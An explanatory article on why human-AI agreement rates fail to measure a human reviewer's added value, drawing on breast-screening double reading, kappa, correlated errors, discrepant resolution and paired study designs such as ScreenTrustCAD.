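# Measuring What a Human Reviewer Adds When Human and AI Mostly Agree: Lessons from Double Reading in Breast Screening

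## How double reading works and why it bears on checking an AI

In double reading, two people judge the same mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, before a screening programme decides whether the woman needs further tests. This is standard in Europe, while a single reader is the norm in the United States (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*). Almost every mammogram is normal, so two competent readers agree on almost all of them. Screening programmes have therefore had to work out for decades what a second reader contributes when that reader so rarely disagrees with the first. Anyone who employs people to check an AI system's decisions now has the same problem.

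Suppose an AI sorts cases into those that need attention and those that do not, and a person checks its decisions and agrees with 97 out of every 100. The three disagreements may be the AI's only serious mistakes, all caught by the person. Or the AI may have been right all three times, while the person missed real mistakes among the other 97. The agreement rate (the share of all cases in which the two give the same verdict) is 97% either way. To decide whether to keep the check, we need to know the reviewer's marginal value, which is the change in correct and incorrect final decisions compared with the same system without the reviewer. "Reviewer" here means the person who checks, whether or not they can see the decision they are checking, and "first opinion" means that decision, whether a person or an AI made it.

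Screening is a good place to study this quantity because programmes record each reader's verdict separately, the truth about many cases becomes known later, and the number of women screened is very large. The English programme alone screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

### One mammogram, from first reading to follow-up

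Norway's programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and its cancer registry keeps unusually complete records. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) used those records to trace 487,118 women through every step.

Two radiologists read each mammogram independently and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the screen is negative and the programme contacts the woman again in two years. If either gives a 2 or more, the case goes to arbitration. In Norway, the two radiologists then discuss the case and bring in a third if they cannot settle it. They either dismiss the case, making the screen negative, or recall the woman for further tests.

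Out of every 1,000 women in the Norwegian data, both radiologists passed about 897. Another 74 were discordant cases, in which one radiologist gave a score of 1 and the other gave 2 or more. Both radiologists flagged the remaining 29. The discordant and flagged cases, 103 in all, went to arbitration, which dismissed 62 and recalled 41.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) shows what happened after recall in Germany. It covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. For a little over half of them, an AI supported at least one radiologist. Of every 1,000 women screened, 42 were recalled for further tests, which can include ultrasound, magnified views or magnetic resonance imaging. Of those 42, 10 had a biopsy (a tissue sample for the laboratory) and 6 had cancer. The 36 recalled women without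 cancer had what is called a false positive recall. The Norwegian programme also found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, nearly a quarter of them in women whose mammogram one of the two radiologists had judged normal.

Some women with a negative screen develop symptoms and are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next invitation. These are interval cancers, and the Norwegian registry recorded 911 within two years, or 1.9 per 1,000 women. Arbitration had dismissed 117 of these women, and another 59 had come back for tests that found nothing. Both radiologists had given a score of 1 to the remaining 735, about four out of five of the 911.

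Those 735 cases are the registry's closest count of joint misses, real problems that both readers pass as normal. The count is rough because some of the tumours will have grown after the screen. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists who knew the diagnosis could see only 20 to 25% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. Arbitration could not have caught any of the 735, because cases that both readers pass do not go to arbitration.

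### How programmes vary

A blinded second reader cannot see the first reader's verdict. Centres largely follow local habit in deciding whether to blind. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) found that 23 of 43 English centres did not blind the second reader, 14 did and 6 mixed the two. Where blinding was switched on, the software displayed the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, the second reader starts blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion.

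The habit affects how much independent evidence a second opinion provides. When the first reader in the English data wanted a recall, a blinded second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time and an unblinded one 33.0%. Most centres used only blinded or only unblinded reading, so other differences between centres may explain part of that gap. But if unblinded readers do accept some recalls they would otherwise have questioned, those cases look like agreements and, at many centres, skip arbitration.

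Arbitration also varies between English centres. Some use a single third reader and others a group, and some arbitrate only discordant cases while others arbitrate every proposed recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared two London centres that differ in which cases they arbitrate. The centre that arbitrated only discordant cases sent 3.9% of its mammograms to arbitration, while the centre that arbitrated all recalls sent 11.3%. Readers at the second centre also raised more false alarms, with 11% of women without cancer flagged by at least one reader, compared with 6% at the first. After arbitration, the figure was between 3 and 4% at both centres.

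Readers seem to flag more freely when they know colleagues will look again. So a reader's individual record means little unless we know what the programme does with a flag, and the same caution applies to an AI whose flags go to a human for a second look. Arbitrating every recall can also undo a false alarm that both readers share.

### The measures

All of this research uses five measures. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) give round numbers for them, pooled from three studies of film mammography. Of 1,000 women, 7 have cancer. Double reading with arbitration finds 6 of the cancers and misses 1. It recalls 40 women who do not have cancer and correctly passes the other 953.

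| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls | 6 of 7, or 86% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall | 953 of 993, or 96% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 6 of 46, or 13% |
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women whom the programme recalls | 46 of 1,000, or 4.6% |
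| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found through screening per 1,000 women screened | 6 per 1,000 |

With so few cancers, rounding matters: the guideline's own pooled estimate of sensitivity is 83%, with a confidence interval from 67 to 94%.

A programme can work out the last three measures from its own records soon after the recalled women have had their tests. Sensitivity and specificity are harder to measure because they also depend on the cancers that everyone missed, and the results vary with how long researchers follow the women and which cancers they count. The Norwegian figures give a sensitivity of about 77% if the total is the 3,024 cancers found at screening plus the 911 interval cancers. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round. Two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48% on that count, but 93%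 when only the cancers found at the original screen were included. Sensitivities from different studies are therefore comparable only after checking the follow-up time and the cancers counted in each. Detection rates need similar care, since England finds 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women and Norway about 6, probably in part because English women wait three years between screens.

### Where the human stands

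"Human review" of an AI covers several quite different jobs, and screening has tried at least four of them.

The human role closest to ordinary double reading is that of an independent co-reader. The AI and the human each judge the case without access to the other's verdict, and both verdicts count. ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study, tested one radiologist paired with an AI in this way. It also tested the AI alone and two radiologists plus the AI (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*).

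A second reader's task changes if they see the AI's answer, and it matters whether they see it before or after making their own judgement. The German study included both arrangements. Its software marked some mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before any human had looked at them. It also had a "safety net" that showed an alert after the radiologist had called a mammogram unsuspicious, if the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspect region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted just under half. Only the safety net leaves a record of the radiologist's own judgement from before the AI could influence it.

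People can also serve only as arbiters of disagreements. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran an AI in the background of routine double reading in Aberdeen and kept its results from the readers. Humans took a further look, with the AI's markings in front of them, only when the AI proposed a recall and the routine process did not, which happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. An arbiter already knows that the case is contested. Arbiters also see a very different mix of cases than ordinary readers do, so how often they side with the AI cannot be compared with an ordinary agreement rate.

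Finally, the human may read only the cases that the AI selects. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and found several "gatekeeper" designs, in which the AI passes low-risk mammograms as normal and no person reads them. The share of mammograms that skipped human reading ranged from 20 to 70%. Most of these designs have only been simulated on past data. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's risk score determined whether a second one did too. Italian medical societies have since called for a similar division of labour, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

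Under the stricter version, even a very good reviewer cannot correct the AI's mistakes in cases they never receive. In the German study, the AI tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI-supported group as normal, but radiologists could still disagree, and the programme found cancer in 20 of those women. If nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the programme would have missed all 20 cancers at that screen. Twenty is a small number out of 154,891, and a service short of radiologists might reasonably accept missing that many.

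### Three comparisons that get mixed up

Much of the confusion about whether humans "add value" beside an AI comes from treating three comparisons as one.

- **Removing a human** compares two human readers with one. No AI need be involved, and this is what the older literature on double reading measures.
- **Replacing a human with an AI** compares two humans with one human plus an AI. Most of the recent screening studies ask some version of this.
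- **Adding a human to an AI** compares the AI alone with the AI plus a human. This is the comparison that gives the marginal value of a person who checks an AI.

The answers can differ widely, as in this invented example. Suppose that in 10,000 women, two human readers with arbitration find 60 cancers and recall 400 women who have none. One human alone finds 54 and recalls 450 women without cancer. One human and an AI, with people arbitrating, find 62 and recall 390 without cancer. The AI alone finds 61 and recalls 700 without cancer. Removing the second human means 6 fewer cancers are found, while replacing that human with the AI means 2 more are found. Adding people to the AI finds only 1 more cancer but spares 310 women a false positive recall. Someone who used the first result to estimate the value of a human check on an AI would misjudge both the size and the kind of benefit.

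The effect of replacing a human reader with an AI depends on which reader is replaced. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation on 249,402 mammograms, tested the same AI in place of the first reader and then in place of the second. Replacing the first reader made no detectable difference to accuracy, though more cases went to arbitration, while replacing the second lowered sensitivity by 1.58%. Replacement also doesn't eliminate all of the replaced reader's work. When Warren and colleagues substituted an AI for the second reader, the number of ordinary readings halved, but arbitrations more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only discordant cases.

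The July 2026 printing of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favours two readers over one. It advises against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI, and it favours double reading with AI support over double reading without it. The guideline panel rates the evidence for the last two recommendations as very low certainty. None of the three recommendations compares an AI working alone with an AI that a person checks.

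That comparison is also rare in the research. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, four of which included an arm in which the AI worked alone. They left those arms out of their pooled analysis because the arms have no direct counterpart in clinical practice. That seems reasonable for a screening service choosing between workflows, but anyone who wants to know what a human check adds to an AI needs the AI-only arm as a baseline.

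## Why the agreement rate does not measure the reviewer's value

When the baseline is an AI working alone, a reviewer can change the outcome of a case only by disagreeing with the AI. Whether the change helps depends on the truth about that case. Each verdict is either "flag" (ask for further action) or "pass" (treat the case as normal), so sorting cases by both verdicts and by the truth produces eight groups.

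| | Both flag | AI passes, reviewer flags | AI flags, reviewer passes | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real problem** | Shared detection | Rescue | Dismissal | Joint miss |
| **No problem** | Shared false alarm | New false alarm | Clearance | Correct pass |

The agreement rate is the total of the two outer columns, regardless of row. The reviewer's marginal value comes entirely from the two inner columns.

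### The marginal value formula

Working alone, the AI finds the shared detections and also the problems that the reviewer would dismiss. Once the reviewer joins, the system keeps the shared detections. It loses a dismissal if arbitration sides with the reviewer, and it gains a rescue on the same condition. Subtracting the first total from the second leaves:

*added detections = upheld rescues − upheld dismissals*

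The same subtraction for cases without a problem gives:

*added false alarms = upheld new false alarms − upheld clearances*

This second figure is negative when the reviewer removes more false alarms than they create. To combine the two, a service has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed problem:

*marginal value = added detections − w × added false alarms − cost of reviewing*

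The weight *w* is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one detection, and the cost term is measured in detections. The formula assumes that only disagreements go to arbitration. Where arbiters review every recall, as at one of the two London centres, the formula needs extra terms for the shared flags they overturn.

Medical statisticians choose *w* with a method called net benefit, which sets *w* to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the lowest probability of disease at which someone would still act. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so *w* is 1/19. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses the same conversion for software that screens for opioid misuse.

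The choice of weight is a judgement. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the method to Peirce, who counted a profit for each true positive and subtracted a loss for each false positive. It also notes that in most applications nobody can measure either quantity, so it is worth trying a range of weights to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

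In a hypothetical screening service, 700 of 100,000 cases are cancers. The AI alone finds 600 of them and raises 2,400 false alarms. Two reviewers each check all of its decisions.

| | Reviewer one | Reviewer two |
|---|---|---|
| Shared detections | 580 | 580 |
| Rescues | 60 | 0 |
| Dismissals | 20 | 20 |
| Joint misses | 40 | 100 |
| Shared false alarms | 980 | 980 |
| New false alarms | 1,500 | 1,560 |
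| Clearances | 1,420 | 1,420 |
| Correct passes | 95,400 | 95,340 |
| **Disagreements with the AI** | **3,000** | **3,000** |
| **Agreement rate** | **97%** | **97%** |

Suppose first that the reviewer always has the last word. Reviewer one adds 40 detections and 80 false alarms. With *w* at 1/19, the net value is about 36 detections before costs, and it stays positive unless the service considers a false alarm at least half as bad as a missed cancer. Reviewer two loses 20 detections and adds 140 false alarms, so the net value is negative at any *w*.

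Arbitration changes these values without changing the agreement rate. Suppose the arbiters uphold five-sixths of rescues, a quarter of dismissals, a fifth of new false alarms and half of clearances. Reviewer one now adds 45 detections and removes 410 false alarms, for a value of about 67. Reviewer two loses 5 detections but removes 398 false alarms, for a value of about 16. If the reading and arbitrating cost as much as the service would pay to find 50 more cancers, only reviewer one is worth keeping, and without arbitration neither reviewer would be.

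Real data can also show that accuracy depends on who settles the disagreements. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as spotting unsafe plans or deceptive answers. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict. The humans were right and the AI model Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Always accepting the human verdict would therefore have lowered accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 62.5%. An arbiter who always picked the right side would have raised it to 78.0%. On average, the automatic rules the researchers tried for choosing between human and AI answers achieved almost none of that gain.

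### Why rare problems keep agreement high

In the invented service, cancers make up 0.7% of cases. If a reviewer went from agreeing with the AI on every cancer to disagreeing on every one, agreement would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the 97% agreement rate comes from healthy women whom both readers pass, and passing a healthy woman usually takes little skill.

The AI flags 3,000 of the 100,000 cases, so a reviewer who clicked "normal" every time without looking would agree with it 97% of the time. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, makes the same point about agreement with the truth. If 5% of people have a disease, a test that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time.

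*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2007, shows that agreement between two tests can rise when a condition is rarer, even if neither test improves. In its example, two tests agree on 95.9% of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. Quadrupling the number of healthy people, with the tests unchanged, raises agreement to 97.5% but lowers the share of one test's positive results that the other confirms from 90.9% to 76.8%.

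So a high agreement rate may depend more on the mix of cases than on either reader. For the same reason, agreement rates from two services are hard to compare unless real problems are about equally common in both.

### What kappa and separate agreement rates repair

Statisticians have long known about this weakness, and the usual remedy is Cohen's kappa. It asks how far two readers exceed the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags:

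*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The reviewer who clicks "normal" every time has a kappa of zero, because their observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 97%. For reviewers one and two, chance agreement is about 94% and kappa is 0.49.

However, kappa is also sensitive to how rare a verdict is. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) examined the verdicts of two veterinary specialists on whether dogs were fit to breed. The specialists agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%) and approved all but a few, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that approvals and rejections were about equally common, keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can even be negative when observed agreement is high, as in one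 scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

One proposed adjustment, PABAK, removes the influence of rarity by computing twice the observed agreement minus one, so it is just the agreement rate on a different scale. Reviewer one, reviewer two and the person who never looks would all score 0.94.

A more useful repair is to report agreement on flags and agreement on passes separately. If *a* is the number of cases both readers flag, *d* the number both pass, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement, then:

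*positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)*

*negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)*

In the invented service these are 51% and 98.5%, so the readers often disagree about whom to flag, which the 97% does not show. The FDA prefers a version that uses one test as the point of comparison, and its guidance gives an example. Two new tests each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 people. The first new test misses 19 people whom the older test flagged and flags 1 whom it passed, and for the second these numbers are reversed. Overall agreement is 96.5% for both, but positive agreement is 68% for the first and 98% for the second.

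None of this distinguishes reviewer one from reviewer two. Each flags 1,560 cases that the AI passed and passes 1,440 that it flagged. Each shares 1,560 flags and 95,440 passes with the AI. Any statistic that uses only the reviewer's and the AI's verdicts must therefore be the same for both reviewers, even if it corrects for chance. The reviewers differ in how many of the 1,560 cases they flagged and the AI passed were cancers, and finding that out requires information beyond the verdicts.

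A higher score is not necessarily better, because a reviewer who copies the AI has a kappa of 1 and contributes nothing. A manager who sets reviewers a target for either measure of agreement pushes them towards copying the AI.

### What the agreement rate can rule out

The agreement rate gives only an upper limit on the reviewer's value. Every rescue, dismissal, new false alarm and clearance is a disagreement, so a reviewer who disagrees with the AI 3,000 times can change at most 3,000 final decisions, for better or worse.

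At 97% agreement, the limit is too high to be useful. The AI missed only 100 cancers, so a reviewer who disagreed with it 3,000 times could have rescued all of them or none. If agreement were 99.99%, there would be only 10 disagreements in 100,000 cases. Even if all 10 were rescues and arbitration upheld every one, they would not justify a cost equal to 50 detections. The agreement rate can therefore show only that a check isn't worth its cost, and only when agreement is very high.

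Even then, the limit covers only the value a reviewer adds through verdicts on individual cases. It leaves out, for example, the value of noticing that the AI has started to fail on images from a new machine. The limit also applies only to the current way of working, because reviewers who see the AI's answer first might disagree with it more often if they judged cases without seeing it.

### Errors that coincide

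How many of the AI's misses a reviewer can rescue depends on whether the two tend to miss the same cases. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* sets out the arithmetic for two tests. Among real problems:

*joint miss rate = first reader's miss rate × second reader's miss rate + covariance*

The covariance is zero if the two miss problems independently, and positive if each is more likely to miss a problem that the other misses. In the invented service, the AI misses 100 of 700 cancers and reviewer one misses 60. If their misses were independent, they would have about 9 in common. They have 40 in common, so reviewer one catches 60 of the cancers the AI misses instead of about 91.

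Reviewer two finds 580 of the 700 cancers, a sensitivity of 83%, which would look respectable in a test of individual skill. But the 120 cancers this reviewer misses include all 100 that the AI misses. If their errors were independent, both would miss only about 17. A reviewer's own accuracy therefore does not measure what the reviewer adds to the AI either.

Even readers who never communicate are likely to make some of the same errors, because some cases are harder than others. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

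For hospitals that want a language model to check clinicians, Amoei and colleagues propose measuring this overlap in advance. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%, so the ratio of actual to expected joint errors is 2.1. They suggest rejecting a model if this ratio exceeds 1.2, but showing that it is below 1.2 takes a lot of data. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass in 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

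There is some direct evidence from mammography that the blind spots of AI and radiologists partly overlap. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) studied 729 cancers from Australian screening in women whom two radiologists had cleared at their previous mammogram. An expert panel judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible on that earlier mammogram and missed by the radiologists. Two AI models had sensitivities of 83% and 80% for these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% for the rest. The study included no known interval cancers, so it provides little evidence about tumours that screening never found.

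Repeating the same test is close to a worst case for a second check. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, looked at patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the second test's errors had been independent of the first's, counting a positive result on either test would have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer and added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. The repeat therefore made the observed results worse, however heavily a detected cancer is weighted against a false alarm, although an estimate based on only 10 cancers is very imprecise.

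This matters when deciding whether to replace a human reviewer with a second AI. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well humans and four AI models spotted fabricated legal evidence. Correlations in which images they judged correctly were 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between humans and any one model. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.60 between two models from different companies and 0.41 between humans and a model.

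The overlap between models may also grow as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for that and still found that similarity rose with capability. Both studies predate the current generation of models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

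A weak correlation between the reviewer's errors and the AI's does not guarantee a good reviewer. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every case would make errors entirely independent of the AI's. They would catch half of the 100 cancers it missed, but would also flag about 48,000 healthy women it had correctly cleared.

People can also become less independent once they work with an AI. Shi and colleagues gave some raters help from Google's Gemini, which split each task into parts and usually filled in suggested answers. Human accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the items that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, the humans were right 21.8% of the time with help and 36.2% without. The comparison was observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference. An evaluation that reported only the humans' overall accuracy would have shown an improvement even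 though they caught fewer of the AI's errors.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Joint errors also make discrepant resolution, a common shortcut, unreliable. Because checking the truth of every case is expensive, an evaluator sends only the disagreements to a more reliable judge, corrects the records and recomputes accuracy, which leaves the joint errors uncorrected. The FDA guidance calls this practice "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of not knowing the truth.

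The guidance uses the same 220 people as before, now treating the older test as an imperfect standard for the new one. The tests agree on 211 people and disagree on 9. A definitive test of those 9 shows that the new test was right about 8 and the older test about 1. The evaluator corrects the older test's 8 wrong results and assumes that all 211 agreements are correct. Agreement appears to rise from 95.9% to 99.5%.

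The assumption is false because both tests were wrong about the same 7 people, 6 of whom had the condition. The new test's sensitivity would be 45 out of 46, or 98%, if calculated from the corrected records. Its real sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86%.

The procedure can only raise apparent agreement, because it turns disagreements into agreements and never the reverse. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise it too.

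When the shortcut is applied to human review of an AI, a bad reviewer makes the AI look good. Suppose the AI's true sensitivity is 86%, and the invented service establishes the truth for each reviewer's 3,000 disagreements with the AI but assumes that every agreement was correct. With reviewer one, the service finds 60 cancers that the AI missed and estimates the AI's sensitivity at 96%. With reviewer two, it finds no missed cancers and estimates the AI's sensitivity at 100%.

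*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that statisticians typically advise against investigating only the results on which two tests disagree, because the resulting estimates are biased. Researchers still do it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared a new test for brain infections with established ones and investigated 62 discrepant results. Positive agreement rose from 85.4% to 95.3% after the investigation. They reported both figures, so readers can use the first.

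The marginal value formula uses only the disagreements, so establishing the truth about those cases is enough to count rescues, dismissals, new false alarms and clearances. Valid study designs make use of this. But sensitivity and overall accuracy also depend on the cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed, so they can't be calculated from the disagreements alone. Whoever judges the disagreements also has to be accurate. In many workplaces the judge would be a senior colleague, who may make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

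The FDA says that to estimate accuracy without bias, evaluators must also establish the truth for at least some of the cases on which the readers agree. Statistical modelling can reduce the work. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* reports that adjudicating 307 of 4,302 cases gave estimates close to those of a separate validation. But when problems are rare, a small random sample of agreements reveals little about how often both readers miss one. Reviewer one and the AI both passed 95,440 cases, of which 40, or about 1 in 2,400, were cancers. A random sample of 1,000 of those cases would have about a two in three chance of containing no cancers.

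## Study designs that learn from disagreements

Screening services cannot biopsy thousands of apparently healthy women just to count the cancers their readers missed. Researchers therefore learn whether cancer was present in many of the flagged women, but know much less about everyone else. This information is enough to show which of two reading strategies finds more cancers, and by what proportion. Researchers have to add some random selection to learn how many cancers both strategies miss, or whether acting on one verdict helps patients more than acting on the other.

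### Following up only the flagged cases

In a paired screen-positive design, all the readers judge the same cases, and researchers establish the truth only for cases that at least one reader flags. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, point out that such a study cannot give an unbiased true positive rate for either test, though it can give the ratio of the two rates. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, credit Schatzkin and colleagues with showing that researchers can estimate this ratio without checking the cases that were negative on both tests.

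The algebra is short. Let *a* be the number of cancers that both strategies find, *b* the number that only the first finds, *c* the number that only the second finds, and *m* the number that both miss. The first strategy's sensitivity is (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *m*), and the second's is (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *m*). The denominators are identical because both strategies cover the same women, so dividing one sensitivity by the other removes the unknown *m*:

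*relative true positive fraction = (a + b) / (a + c)*

The same division works for false positive recalls.

This can be tried on the published counts from ScreenTrustCAD. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, the two radiologists found 250, and all three readers together found 269. The two strategies therefore had 261 + 250 − 269 = 242 cancers in common. The totals for false positive recalls can be split the same way.

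| | Both strategies | Radiologist plus AI only | Two radiologists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer** | 242 | 19 | 8 |
| **Recalled, no cancer found** | 1,227 | 68 | 152 |

Both strategies include the first radiologist, so the 19 cancers were flagged only by the AI and the 8 only by the second radiologist. The relative true positive fraction is 261/250, or 1.04, and the equivalent ratio for false positive recalls is 1,295/1,379, or 0.94.

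The table leaves out the 53,865 women who were not recalled, and an unknown number of them had cancer. If none did, the two radiologists had a sensitivity of 250/269, or 93%. If 100 did, it was 250/369, or 68%. The ratio of 1.04 is the same in both cases. Specificity is about 97.5% either way, because so many of the women are healthy.

The arbiters cleared 4,286 of those 53,865 women after at least one reader had flagged them, and these women had no further tests. A cancer therefore counted as found only if a reader flagged it, the arbiters upheld the flag and a biopsy confirmed it. The ratio compares whole strategies, including arbitration, and is a weaker measure of how well each reader detects cancers.

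### How precise the ratio is

Researchers calculate the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, which has this standard error:

*standard error = √[(b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c))]*

For the cancers above, the standard error is √[27 / (261 × 250)], or 0.0203. The logarithm of 1.044 is 0.0431. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 1.003 to 1.086, which matches the published 1.00 to 1.09.

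Only the discordant cancers appear in the numerator. The 242 shared cancers make the estimate more precise but cannot favour either strategy, so the result depends on 19 cancers against 8. This difference is less decisive than it may sound, because the p-value depends on the test used. Dembrower and colleagues report a p-value of 0.017 for the superiority of the radiologist plus AI, which matches a one-sided test on these counts. A two-sided test gives 0.034, and an exact two-sided test gives 0.052.

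Even so, a paired study needs far fewer women than one that compares separate groups. Suppose researchers had instead put 55,581 women in each of two groups and found 261 cancers in one and 250 in the other. Chance differences between the groups would widen the confidence interval for the ratio of detection rates, which would run from 0.88 to 1.24. To match the precision of the paired study, the researchers would need about 19 times as many women in each group, or 2.1 million altogether, roughly the number the English programme screens in a year.

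The factor of 19 comes from (2*a* + *b* + *c*) / (*b* + *c*), which equals 1 / (1 − positive agreement) when positive agreement is calculated among cancers alone. Although high agreement is little evidence of a reviewer's value, the more often two strategies find the same cancers, the fewer participants a paired study needs to measure that value compared with an unpaired one.

Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe (2002), in *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests*, proposed planning such studies around the confidence interval. Researchers first decide how large a loss of detection they could tolerate, then recruit enough people that the interval for an acceptable strategy is likely to rule out a larger loss. A strategy whose interval does so is called "non-inferior".

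Dembrower and colleagues set the non-inferiority limit at a 15% loss because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in earlier research had been 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. If the AI had still found its 19 extra cancers but the second radiologist alone had found 42 instead of 8, with the two radiologists' total unchanged at 250, the radiologist plus AI would have found 227 cancers. That result would still have passed as non-inferior.

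High expected agreement also allows very small studies. The Aberdeen study ran an AI in the background of routine double reading, and de Vries gives its planning figures in the *Reporting Summary*. The researchers expected the AI workflow and routine reading to agree on 95% of confirmed cancers. With a 10% limit, they calculated that 65 cancers would be enough, and they eventually had 106. They therefore expected the two workflows to disagree on about three of the 65 cancers. If the workflows had disagreed more often, 65 cancers would have given a less reliable answer than planned.

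### Adding a reader who can only add flags

Replacing one reader with another can lose cancers as well as gain them. Adding a reader cannot reduce the number of detections before arbitration if any one flag sends the case forward, which *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls the "believe the positive" rule. Every case that was flagged before is still flagged, so *c* is zero.

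Testing whether the extra reader increases detection is then almost uninformative, since a single extra cancer puts the ratio above 1. It is more useful to measure how many more cancers are found and how many more women are sent to arbitration or recalled unnecessarily. In the Swedish counts, adding the AI to two radiologists raised the number of cancers found from 250 to 269, a ratio of 1.08 with an interval from 1.04 to 1.11. It also sent 1,898 more women to arbitration and caused 68 more false positive recalls, or about 100 arbitrations and between three and four false positive recalls for each extra cancer.

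After arbitration, the guarantee no longer holds. Arbiters with many more flags to settle may start dismissing some they would previously have upheld. A paired study cannot detect this, because each case goes through arbitration once and the result counts for every strategy that flagged it. In ScreenTrustCAD, the arbiters could see the AI's markings on every case, so even the results for "two radiologists" came from arbiters who had AI assistance.

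Dembrower and colleagues also note that the study cannot compare how many interval cancers each strategy would leave. Every woman had the benefit of all three readers, so no group experienced only one strategy.

### Randomising only the disagreements

Counting cancers does not show whether finding them helped anyone. To learn that, researchers need to follow patients' health, usually in a two-arm trial that randomly assigns each person to one test or the other. The problem with this design is that most people would receive the same treatment whichever test they had.

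Such trials can easily be too small. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, describe one that assigned 126 patients with swallowing problems to one of two examinations. Afterward, 18.4% of one group and 12% of the other developed pneumonia, a difference that chance could easily explain. They calculate that a trial would need 986 patients to detect a difference of that size reliably.

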